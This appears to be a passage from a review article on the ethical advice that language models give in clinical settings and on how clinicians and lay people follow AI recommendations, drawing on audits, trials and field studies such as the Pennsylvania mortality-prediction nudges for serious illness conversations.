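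Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more over dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer. The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Only 0.2 to 6.2 percent of each model's answers went against the majority choice, compared with about 17 percent of people's. Even when Dickerson and colleagues allowed a coin flip, the models rarely chose it. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models agree with people more and express more indecision, but still not in the same pattern as people.

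*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite about coin flips. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In its main scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug use.

Hosseini and colleagues found that people and models held the patient almost equally responsible for the harmful habit, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 percent of people chose the patient without the habit. Models using extended reasoning chose that patient only 9.4 percent of the time, and models without it 24.7 percent. Most of the models' other answers recommended deciding at random. The models also rated deciding on the basis of past behaviour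 as more unfair, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.9 for people.

The difference between the two studies seems to come from their cases. Hosseini and colleagues made the patients identical apart from the behaviour and its history, and stipulated that the behaviour's medical effects were equal. A model that declined to count past behaviour therefore had no other basis for choosing between the patients. Changing the wording of the random option to "flip a coin" made no real difference. Neither study shows that models in general are decisive or indecisive, because that depends on the grounds the case gives them for choosing.

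The models' choices also depended more than people's on whether the patient could have known about the risk. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4 percent of the time when the patient had known and 12.6 percent of the time when the patient had no access to the information, while people's answers barely changed.

These results do not show that the models were wrong, because there is no consensus among ethicists that a history of smoking should count against someone who needs a kidney, although many people think it should. In practice, a physician who sees that a model's answer about responsibility matches her own may wrongly assume that its allocation will too. The average also hides large differences between models. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit, so a hospital could reverse the advice by changing supplier.

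### Checking answers against a rulebook

Auditors can score answers as right or wrong when they have an agreed set of rules. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) turned 168 articles of Chinese regulations on assisted reproduction into 906 open questions and 80 multiple-choice questions. Between July and September 2025, they tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded.

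On the open questions, the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 broke a rule, gave unsafe advice or omitted a necessary warning in 3.75 percent of its answers, the lowest share of any model. A small version of the same model had the highest share, 29.91 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 16 percent. Another program scored the answers and was wrong about one time in ten on the two safety measures. Those errors are too few to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but small differences among the best ones mean little.

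Some errors were serious. One of the best-scoring models encouraged an infertile couple to use sperm from the wife's brother. Several models gave conflicting answers to two questions about the same rule, that sperm from one donor may make at most five women pregnant. At least one answer from each of these models was therefore wrong, but a model that gave the same wrong limit both times would have looked more reliable.

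Xu and colleagues also scored whether the models cited any relevant law, guideline or ethical principle. They describe weak citation as a problem for all eight models, but the large DeepSeek model got credit for a citation in 736 answers and GPT-4 Turbo in 7. The models could often state the regulations when asked directly, so a missing citation did not always mean that a model lacked the information. A nurse who receives advice without a source could ask for one and check it.

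This kind of test has limited use in ethics. It can show whether a model's advice complies with Chinese rules on sperm donation, but not whether those rules are right or what a clinic elsewhere should do. It also can't resolve questions that no regulation settles, such as whether sixteen days on a ventilator counts as "prolonged life support" for a woman who never defined the term.

### Written reasons and what drove the answer

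In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the models' written answers usually mentioned principles on both sides of a case, scoring 0.86 on average on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives both sides equal weight. But the models recommended the same option almost every time. A balanced explanation is therefore poor evidence that the decision was close, though a reader could easily take it that way.

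Models can also give the same recommendation for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' explanations in seven of the cases where all five answers were no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it matters to a team that treats agreement between models as confirmation. One model might recommend withdrawing the ventilator because of the directive and another because of the prognosis. The nurse's evidence about what the patient said would weaken the first reason but not the second.

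Neither comparison shows whether the stated reasons affected the answer, and there is reason to doubt that they did. Hosseini and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found that models' stated values often differ from the choices they make in particular situations. For example, a model's stated values may give great weight to a patient's wishes even though it recommends overriding them in most cases.

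Hosseini and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in the reasoning that some models write before answering. They examined cases where a model held the patient highly responsible but still chose to allocate the kidney at random. In most of these cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility in its written reasoning, then set it aside on grounds of fairness or equal treatment. They conclude that the models deliberately chose not to base the allocation on responsibility.

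That reading fits the models' answers to the fairness question, but the written reasoning can't prove it. The reasoning is more text from the same model, and it could be a respectable justification for an answer that depended on something else. The shift in the models' ratings and choices when the patient had no access to information about the risk is better evidence, because it suggests that this fact affected the outcome.

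VALUEPRISM's developers ran a more direct test on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's preference for one treatment, and either reworded them or reversed their meaning. The models' recommendations changed 3 percent of the time when they were given the same case again, less than 9 percent when a phrase was reworded, and 23 percent when its meaning was reversed. The models were therefore responding to the values in the case as well as to its wording.

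The recommendation stayed the same in about three quarters of the runs with a reversed phrase. That can be reasonable, because other considerations may be strong enough to decide the case either way. But it does cast doubt on some explanations. If a model says it recommends surgery because the patient wants surgery, and still recommends surgery when the patient wants to avoid it, the patient's wish did not decide the matter. The developers could not look for such contradictions in this test because the models returned only a choice.

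A ward could run a simple audit itself. If a model recommends withdrawing the ventilator and cites only the patient's advance directive, the team could enter the case again with the patient's age changed from 84 to 50 and everything else, including the prognosis, unchanged. The team would need to run both versions several times, because a single changed answer could be chance. If the model recommends continuing ventilation more often for the younger patient, age probably affected its answer even though its explanation did not mention it. If the recommendations do not differ, age probably did not decide this case, but some other unmentioned fact might have.

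Mitsuyama and colleagues recommend that researchers look for unfair treatment using matched pairs of cases that differ in only one sensitive attribute. None of these audits compared such changes with the models' explanations of individual recommendations. Until someone does so for ethical advice, staff have good reason to treat a model's explanation as a possible justification to check, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer.

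### One model in many hospitals

Suppose that in one kind of case, 60 percent of physicians would recommend continuing treatment and 40 percent would recommend stopping. If 1,000 such patients each saw a different physician, about 400 would hear a recommendation to stop. If their hospitals all relied on one model that always gave the same answer in such cases, either all 1,000 patients or none of them would hear that recommendation.

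VALUEPRISM's developers call this a deployment monoculture. Even a model with typical values can cause one. Gemini 3 Pro's profile was closest to that of the pooled physicians, but if it were as consistent as an outlier model, it would narrow the range of advice just as much. In a case that splits physicians 60 to 40, even a model that sides with the majority leaves out the view of the other 40 percent.

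Supporters of AI advice might welcome this consistency, since variation between physicians is not valuable in itself. A patient does not benefit from a physician who shares her values if she never meets that physician.

Variation is useful when it gives patients and staff a chance to notice a mistake or hear a better argument. The disagreement between the physician and the nurse brings out the patient's later remark. A daughter who doubts the team's advice can ask another hospital for a second opinion, but if both hospitals consult the same model, she may hear the same judgment twice and take it for independent confirmation. A small bias in the model against refusals of treatment could also spread to every hospital that uses it, and comparing those hospitals would not reveal the bias because they would all share it.

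Using different models would help somewhat. VALUEPRISM's developers found no significant difference between models and physicians in how much their value profiles varied, although with only twelve models the test could have missed one. The models' recommendations, however, were more alike than the physicians'. Pairs of models agreed on 60 to 92 percent of the cases, and pairs of physicians on 38 to 82 percent. Consulting a second model would therefore tend to produce disagreement less often than consulting a second physician.

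A hospital could still put each case to several models and call in a human ethicist when they disagree. On Mitsuyama and colleagues' cases, disagreement among the four larger models would have triggered a consultation about a quarter of the time. But someone has to choose the models and decide whether a majority is enough to settle a case, and both choices affect which values prevail. Mistakes shared by all the models would also go unreviewed, as shared mistakes do under Kempt and Nagel's rule.

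One model could also apply each patient's own priorities instead of its defaults. VALUEPRISM's developers regard this as an open question and cite evidence that current models are hard to steer this way. Even a model that did this perfectly would need someone to tell it the patient's priorities. For the woman on the ventilator, the physician would enter her directive, while the nurse would enter her later remark.

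## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice and whether reasons matter

An AI recommendation affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers have given chatbots' moral advice to members of the public, and they have given clinicians AI advice about diagnoses and drug doses. There is no known published trial in which nurses or physicians received AI advice on an ethical dilemma, so its effect on them can only be inferred from the other two kinds of experiment.

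### Moral advice that contradicted itself

In December 2022, the month after its release, ChatGPT gave moral advice that depended on how people worded the question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers collected three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each participant in an online experiment in the United States.

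Each participant also read one of two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the stranger. The advice came either from ChatGPT, introduced as an AI-powered chatbot, or from an unnamed "moral advisor".

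The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. When ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 63 percent of people thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25 percent when it argued against it. The figures for the moral advisor were 72 and 17 percent.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made also differed according to which advice they had read. Many of them had probably adopted the advice without noticing.

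The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because the others could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. People who agreed with the advice may have remembered it better, which would make the advice look more influential than it was. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could compare the effects of opposite recommendations but not show how far either one moved people from the judgments they would have made without it.

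### The same advice without its reasons

The arguments in ChatGPT's answers may have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in May 2023 in a preregistered experiment, for which they had publicly recorded their plan in advance. They described it in a 2025 preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

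This experiment used only the footbridge dilemma and two of the earlier answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Half the participants read the full answer, and the other half read the same recommendation without the argument for it. As before, the advice came from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The analysis covered the 1,269 people who correctly identified their advisor and its advice. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

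| Source of the advice | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

People followed unreasoned advice at least as readily as reasoned advice, whoever gave it. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the extra effect of ChatGPT's reasons is about −24 to +2 percentage points. Reasons may therefore have had no effect or made the advice less persuasive, but they are unlikely to have made it much more persuasive.

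Disclosing that the adviser was a chatbot also did little to reduce the influence of its advice. In both this experiment and the earlier one, the difference in responses between opposite recommendations was somewhat smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral advisor. The effect of the source was not statistically significant in either experiment, although it came close in the earlier one.

An older chatbot wrote the arguments, which were a few sentences long, and participants had no way to question them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasons like those the ethicist gave in the HIV case would have made a difference.

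### Advice as an escape

Krügel and colleagues think people follow moral advice because choosing between two bad options is stressful and any recommendation offers a way out of the dilemma. In the published version, they write more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

Krügel and colleagues draw their evidence from ratings that participants gave after making their judgment. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 compared with 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they did not follow it more often. Among those who followed the advice, people who believed it came from ChatGPT rated the adviser as having less moral authority than people who believed it came from a moral advisor, yet they found identical advice more plausible. The researchers conclude that people took the advice first and justified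 doing so afterwards, citing the quality of the advice when they could not cite the adviser's authority.

That is possible, but people may have expected less from a chatbot and been impressed by a sensible paragraph. The experiment did not measure whether the dilemma distressed participants or whether the advice relieved them. Some may also have had no firm view about the hypothetical bridge dilemma and taken the recommendation as a hint about the right answer.

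A study from Japan offers some indirect support for the escape reading. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas, then showed them arguments from ChatGPT for the opposite view. About 32 percent changed sides in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma. People who had found the judgment difficult, or had little confidence in it, were more likely to change. General trust in AI and previous use of language models did not predict who changed sides. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to change.

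Everyone in this study saw a counterargument, so some of the reversals may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Tamura and colleagues also did not preregister the study or compare reasoned with unreasoned counterarguments.

Even so, these experiments count against Byrnes and Robinson's prediction that staff would follow optional advice only when it matched their inclinations. Many lay participants changed their minds or followed whichever recommendation they received. If clinicians do the same, optional advice without reasons will affect their decisions, and they may not realise how much.

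Giving staff reasons might then do little to make them more careful, but they would still need reasons to justify the decision to the patient's daughter.

### Asking for advice and following it

People can dislike the idea of AI advice and still be impressed when they read it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 everyday dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. They compared the columnist's replies with replies from GPT-4, which had one of his columns as a style example.

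The main experiment had 642 participants. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human adviser 72.6 percent of the time. A second group read the human and AI replies with their sources labelled and chose the human reply as more useful 53.2 percent of the time. A third group read the same replies without labels and chose the human one 46.3 percent of the time.

The first group was asked whom they would want advice from, a slightly different question from the one the other two groups answered, so the drop from 72.6 percent does not reflect only the quality of the replies. In the pilot study, a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose GPT-4's reply 55.5 percent of the time without knowing the source, which was not clearly different from an even split.

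A nurse who says she would never take moral advice from a chatbot may react differently when she sees an actual answer. But Meincke and colleagues measured which advice people preferred, not whether that advice changed their view of the dilemma. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study changed their judgments in response to ChatGPT even though they gave it less moral authority than a human adviser, so people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to how much advice influences them.

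### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Researchers can test for it by giving clinicians AI advice about treatment, making some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often the clinicians accept the wrong advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a bedside nurse played by a member of the research team. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and, for each one, chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and the physician could revise the doses.

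The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians also had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92 percent, which also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the recommendation. A colleague would probably have caught the error, although physicians had asked for such help in 40 percent of cases before they saw any AI advice.

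The physicians had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The unsafe doses were also meant to look wrong to most specialists. An error of ordinary size on a busy night would probably be harder to catch.

Rejecting a recommendation does not always remove its influence. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose:

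influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

For example, a physician who plans to give 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25, because she moved 50 of the 200 millilitres towards the recommendation. Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician could therefore refuse to let an unsafe dose go ahead and still move her own prescription towards it. Ethical advice could have a similar effect if a physician rejected a program's recommendation to withdraw the ventilator today but set an earlier date for reviewing treatment.

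In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision about stopping the recommendation. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. This result is reassuring, but the experiment did not test whether physicians would listen to a nurse who has evidence against a recommendation they already accept, as in the ventilator case.

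### What physicians did with the explanations

The screen showed four explanations beside every recommendation. The first described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. The third listed the five most important facts about the patient, and the fourth showed the training cases that had most influenced the advice. In theory, a physician who saw an odd recommendation could use these explanations to find out what had gone wrong.

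In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where the physicians looked, and got usable data from 19 of the 38. These physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. Festor and colleagues add that physicians also did not return to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

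The physicians rated the overall usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But how useful they found each type was unrelated to how often they looked at it. Asking clinicians whether they value explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use them.

The two papers describe the same experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Every physician saw all four explanations and there was no comparison group that saw none, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations improved or worsened decisions. Festor and colleagues do cite earlier work on medical images in which explanations failed to help physicians recognise biased models.

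Information about the system's uncertainty may be more useful. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, 15 pharmacists received black-box advice while checking medications, and another 15 received advice that showed how uncertain the system was. Bad black-box advice made pharmacists less accurate. The uncertainty display protected the second group against bad advice to approve a medication they should have rejected, and that group decided faster.

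An AI ethics adviser could also display its uncertainty, but a confidence score would be useful only if it reflected how reliable the advice was. A medication checker's confidence can be compared with how often it is right. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit of ethical recommendations, models' confidence scores did not even indicate whether the models would give the same answer again.

### When clinicians change their answers

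Accepting AI advice is often the right choice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked them four multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physicians consulted GPT-4 and could change their answer. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat freely with the model.

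Half the physicians saw a white man as the patient, and half saw a Black woman with the same script. After the AI advice, accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman. The improvement was about the same, so the advice did not widen the difference between the two groups.

The trial randomised the patient's appearance but not the advice. No group answered the questions twice without help, so part of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Goh and colleagues didn't deliberately test wrong advice, and the physicians' willingness to change their answers, which helped them here, could have hurt them if GPT-4 had been wrong.

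The correct answer to the first question was to send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12 percent of physicians chose it at first. Another 62 percent chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers entered the case into ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. Its advice could then have confirmed a physician's mistake, although a year earlier it had corrected other physicians.

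Most of these experiments are about physicians. The main exception is a pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system, and accepted or rejected the advice. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

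They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They did not accept about 16 percent of the correct ones (112 of 680), including some cases in which time ran out before they answered. Overall, they made the right decision about 66 percent of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48 percent of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

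Participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, but still accepted half of them. A hospital that only surveyed its staff's trust in an AI system could miss how often they accept wrong advice, because people with moderate doubts may still accept advice that seems plausible.

The difference between the 50 percent in this study and the 17 percent in the intensive care simulation does not show that nurses are more easily misled than physicians. The intensive care specialists were judging extreme doses in their own field. Choudhury and colleagues' participants were mostly nurses judging diagnoses, which is not usually their job, and not all the errors were as obvious. A commercial survey panel had recruited the participants, and nobody checked their credentials. The study was not preregistered and did not vary the explanations.

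A choice between "accept" and "reject" also leaves out other ways clinicians often respond. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, intensive care staff accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited. Clinicians could respond to ethical advice in the same way. For example, a team could accept a program's reading of a patient's directive but not its advice to remove the ventilator today.

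### Clinicians say they want explanations

The evidence on clinicians' stated views is clearer than the evidence on their behaviour. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, gave 68 clinicians in Germany one of three cases. In the first, an AI system in intensive care recommended a treatment that departed from guidelines. In the second, an emergency team disagreed with an AI system and had to decide quickly. In the third, a cancer specialist, a patient and an AI system were choosing a treatment together.

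The clinicians tended to agree that they would put explainability before trust, for example by refusing to follow advice they did not understand. Their average agreement ranged from 3.57 to 4.00 on a 5-point scale, depending on the case. They tended to disagree with putting trust first when time was short, with averages between 2.42 and 2.65. Scores for explainability were lower in the emergency case than in the other two, possibly because of the time pressure or another difference between the cases.

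The study did not separately measure whether clinicians would accept the advice. The participants all came from one teaching course, and answers to some of the questions meant to measure the same attitude were only weakly related. Still, their wish for explanations is credible. That does not show that explanations would protect them. In the simulation, the physicians who praised the explanations did not clearly turn to them when the advice was dangerous.

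Moldt and colleagues surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians about threats to their professional identity, such as losing confidence in their own skills or having an AI error undermine their judgment. Students felt more threatened than clinicians. People who expected AI to improve medical practice did not feel significantly less threatened than others. A clinician can therefore welcome the benefits of AI and still worry about its effect on her authority.

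### Patients care when the physician looks

Patients may trust a physician's decision less if they learn that software advised the physician, though they never see most of this software. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in Germany, in which 489 and 570 people imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations.

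In the first experiment, the physician worked without AI, used AI that only highlighted features in an image of the eye, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with the highlighting, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. People who saw the physician use AI that suggested a diagnosis also rated the physician as less trustworthy and worried more that the physician would overlook their individual circumstances. People in all three groups were about equally willing to follow the medical advice.

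Many participants wrote that they feared the physician would rely too much on the AI, and some proposed that the physician make a diagnosis first. The second experiment tested this. When the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it used highlighting. When the physician judged the images first, the difference shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant.

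Kempt and Nagel also recommend that physicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, to keep that diagnosis independent. This order seems to reassure patients too, but the participants were responding to a description of what the physician did, so a physician who recorded a hasty first impression just to see the AI's answer might be trusted as much.

These participants were about 25 years old on average, and none was deciding whether a parent should stay on a ventilator. The daughter might object much more strongly to a program's opinion about the ventilator than to its opinion on an eye scan. The initial preference for human advisers in Meincke and colleagues' experiment suggests she would, but nobody seems to have tested this with families.

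### The missing trial

In these experiments, lay people followed moral advice given without reasons, and clinicians accepted some bad clinical advice. Clinicians may well follow bad ethical advice too, but the experiments do not establish that they would, or how often.

Clinicians differ from Krügel and colleagues' participants in ways that could make them more or less likely to follow AI advice. A nurse who has cared for many dying patients may have firm views, and in Tamura and colleagues' study, people who were more confident in their judgments were less likely to reverse them. She will also have to answer for what she does. But she may be exhausted and distressed by a real decision, which would make a way out of it more attractive than it was to someone spending five minutes on a hypothetical trolley problem.

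The clinical experiments are limited in a different way, because they counted errors using doses and diagnoses that the researchers knew were wrong, and ethical advice has no equivalent set of known answers. Physicians stopped 83 percent of unsafe doses, but they might not stop the same share of bad ethical recommendations, because an unsafe dose conflicts with a chart and a monitor that they can read.

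A trial could instead measure influence by randomly assigning the advice, without establishing which decision was right. Researchers could use the kind of case that divided physicians in the VALUEPRISM audit. One group of clinicians would receive a recommendation to withdraw treatment, another to continue it, and a third would receive no advice. Suppose that 70 percent of the first group chose withdrawal, 45 percent of the second and 60 percent of the third. The advice to withdraw would have raised the share choosing withdrawal by 10 percentage points, and the advice to continue would have lowered it by 15.

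To test whether reasons matter, the experiment would give some clinicians in each advised group only the recommendation, some the recommendation with a sound argument, and some the recommendation with an argument that ignored an important fact in the case. If clinicians rejected the bad argument more often than the good one, the reasons would be helping them judge the advice, as Byrnes and Robinson expect, but not if both arguments moved clinicians equally.

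Such a trial would also need nurses and physicians working in pairs, since testing a nurse alone at a computer can't show what happens to her standing on a ward. The researchers could give only the nurse a fact like the patient's remark about trying the ventilator, then show both participants a program's recommendation for withdrawal. They could record whether she mentioned the remark and whether the physician changed the plan, and compare the results with those from pairs who received no recommendation.

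## What field studies, nurses and physicians report from practice

None of the reports from working hospitals seems to describe staff acting on an AI system's ethical recommendation. Benjamin Collins, the physician who spoke to Kusterbeck about unexplained AI output, searched with colleagues for ethics consultations that involved AI and found no documented cases. He added that ethical problems involving AI may come up without anyone requesting a consultation. Twenter (2026) reports in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* that 32 percent of nurses now use AI every day, but mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work.

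Most of the evidence from practice concerns diagnostic, administrative and prognostic tools that give no ethical advice. The prognostic tools can still affect which patients a doctor asks about their wishes, and when.

### Prompts to talk about dying

Predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the 2026 scoping review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. The best evidence on how these predictions change clinicians' behaviour comes from cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers there wanted oncologists to hold serious illness conversations more often, in which a clinician asks what a patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. Most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation, partly because oncologists recognise fewer than half of the patients who will die within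 six to twelve months.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 78 clinicians in nine clinics. An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email showing how many serious illness conversations they had held and how that number compared with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk who had appointments the following week. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out. Groups of clinics started receiving the prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics with and without them.

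Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, reported the results after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients:

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, appointments with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, appointments with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
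| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

After adjustment for clinic and period, the differences in the first three rows were statistically significant and those in the last two were not.

The trial tested the predictions, the reminders and showing clinicians their colleagues' numbers all together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect. Even with the prompts, clinicians recorded no conversation at 86 percent of appointments with high-risk patients. Some may have lacked time or judged the moment wrong, and others may have had the conversation without recording it in the right place.

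Conversations also became more common with patients the algorithm had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that the prompts got clinicians into the habit of thinking about mortality. If so, the tool may have strengthened a skill that critics expect AI to weaken. But the counts in the weekly emails included conversations with all patients, so clinicians may simply have been trying to raise their counts.

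The cancer centre has since made the text messages routine. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) tested further measures in a trial of 4,450 high-risk patients. With the routine messages alone, 11.2 percent of patients had a recorded conversation within six months. Adding either comparisons with colleagues or a short questionnaire to prepare the patient made no clear difference, but adding both raised the figure to 14.1 percent.

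### Why 10 percent?

The Pennsylvania dashboard listed patients "who may benefit" from a serious illness conversation, which is a mild recommendation to the clinician. To turn estimates of mortality risk into recommendations, the hospital needed a cut-off, and it counted patients as high-risk if their predicted chance of death within 180 days was at least 10 percent.

Some simple arithmetic shows the value judgment in that number. Let B be the benefit of the conversation to a patient who will die within six months, and H the harm of raising the subject with a patient who will live longer. If p is the chance of death, a prompt does more good than harm on average when:

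p × B > (1 − p) × H

With a cut-off of 10 percent, the hospital was in effect treating the benefit of one timely conversation as equal to the harm of up to nine premature ones. A cut-off of 30 percent would imply a ratio of only about two to one. Mortality data cannot show which ratio is right.

A low cut-off is easy to defend because Manz and colleagues regard these conversations as appropriate at any stage of cancer. On that view, a premature conversation does little harm and may do some good. The main drawback would be the clinicians' time it takes, which probably explains the limit on the weekly list. (The list had up to six patients according to the 2020 paper and six or more according to the 2023 paper.) If the limit was six, a busy oncologist might get no prompt about a seventh patient whose risk was well above 10 percent, because six others were at higher risk.

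By the end of follow-up, 35.2 percent of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4 percent of the others. The algorithm separated the groups well, but 622 of the 1,417 deaths were among patients it had not classed as high-risk. Lowering the cut-off would identify more of the patients who died, but would also prompt more conversations with people who had years to live.

A hospital that bought such a tool might never notice that it had made this choice. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* presents a 2026 model for predicting death in care homes that makes the choice more visible. The model reports a probability, and each facility sets its own cut-off according to its resources, the preferences of residents and families, and its capacity for palliative care. Two homes could then treat residents with the same prognosis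 differently because one employs more palliative nurses. Staff would need to know this before telling a family that the program had identified their father as at risk of dying.

Researchers also make a value judgment when they decide what counts as success. Manz and colleagues call the fall in cancer treatment near death a reduction in "low-value cancer care". Less treatment may well have spared patients toxic drugs with little chance of helping, but the trial did not measure quality of life or whether patients got the care they wanted. In the later trial, 62 percent of the patients who answered the questionnaire said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Only about half of those contacted replied, and people may answer differently once they hear their prognosis. Still, patients who are willing to go through everything might not consider less treatment an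 improvement.

An AI prognosis score can also narrow the conversation. Researchers at the University of Colorado and elsewhere interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four academic medical centres, who generally saw AI prognosis as a form of screening for the end of life. Lead author Kathryn Huber told Kusterbeck that clinicians should not focus so much on the score that they neglect quality of life, family and spiritual needs. Her colleague Matthew DeCamp asked whether everyone should be able to see the score in the record or only palliative care staff. This affects nurses directly, because a nurse who can see the score may have to decide what to say when a patient asks how she is doing.

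### Referral unless someone objects

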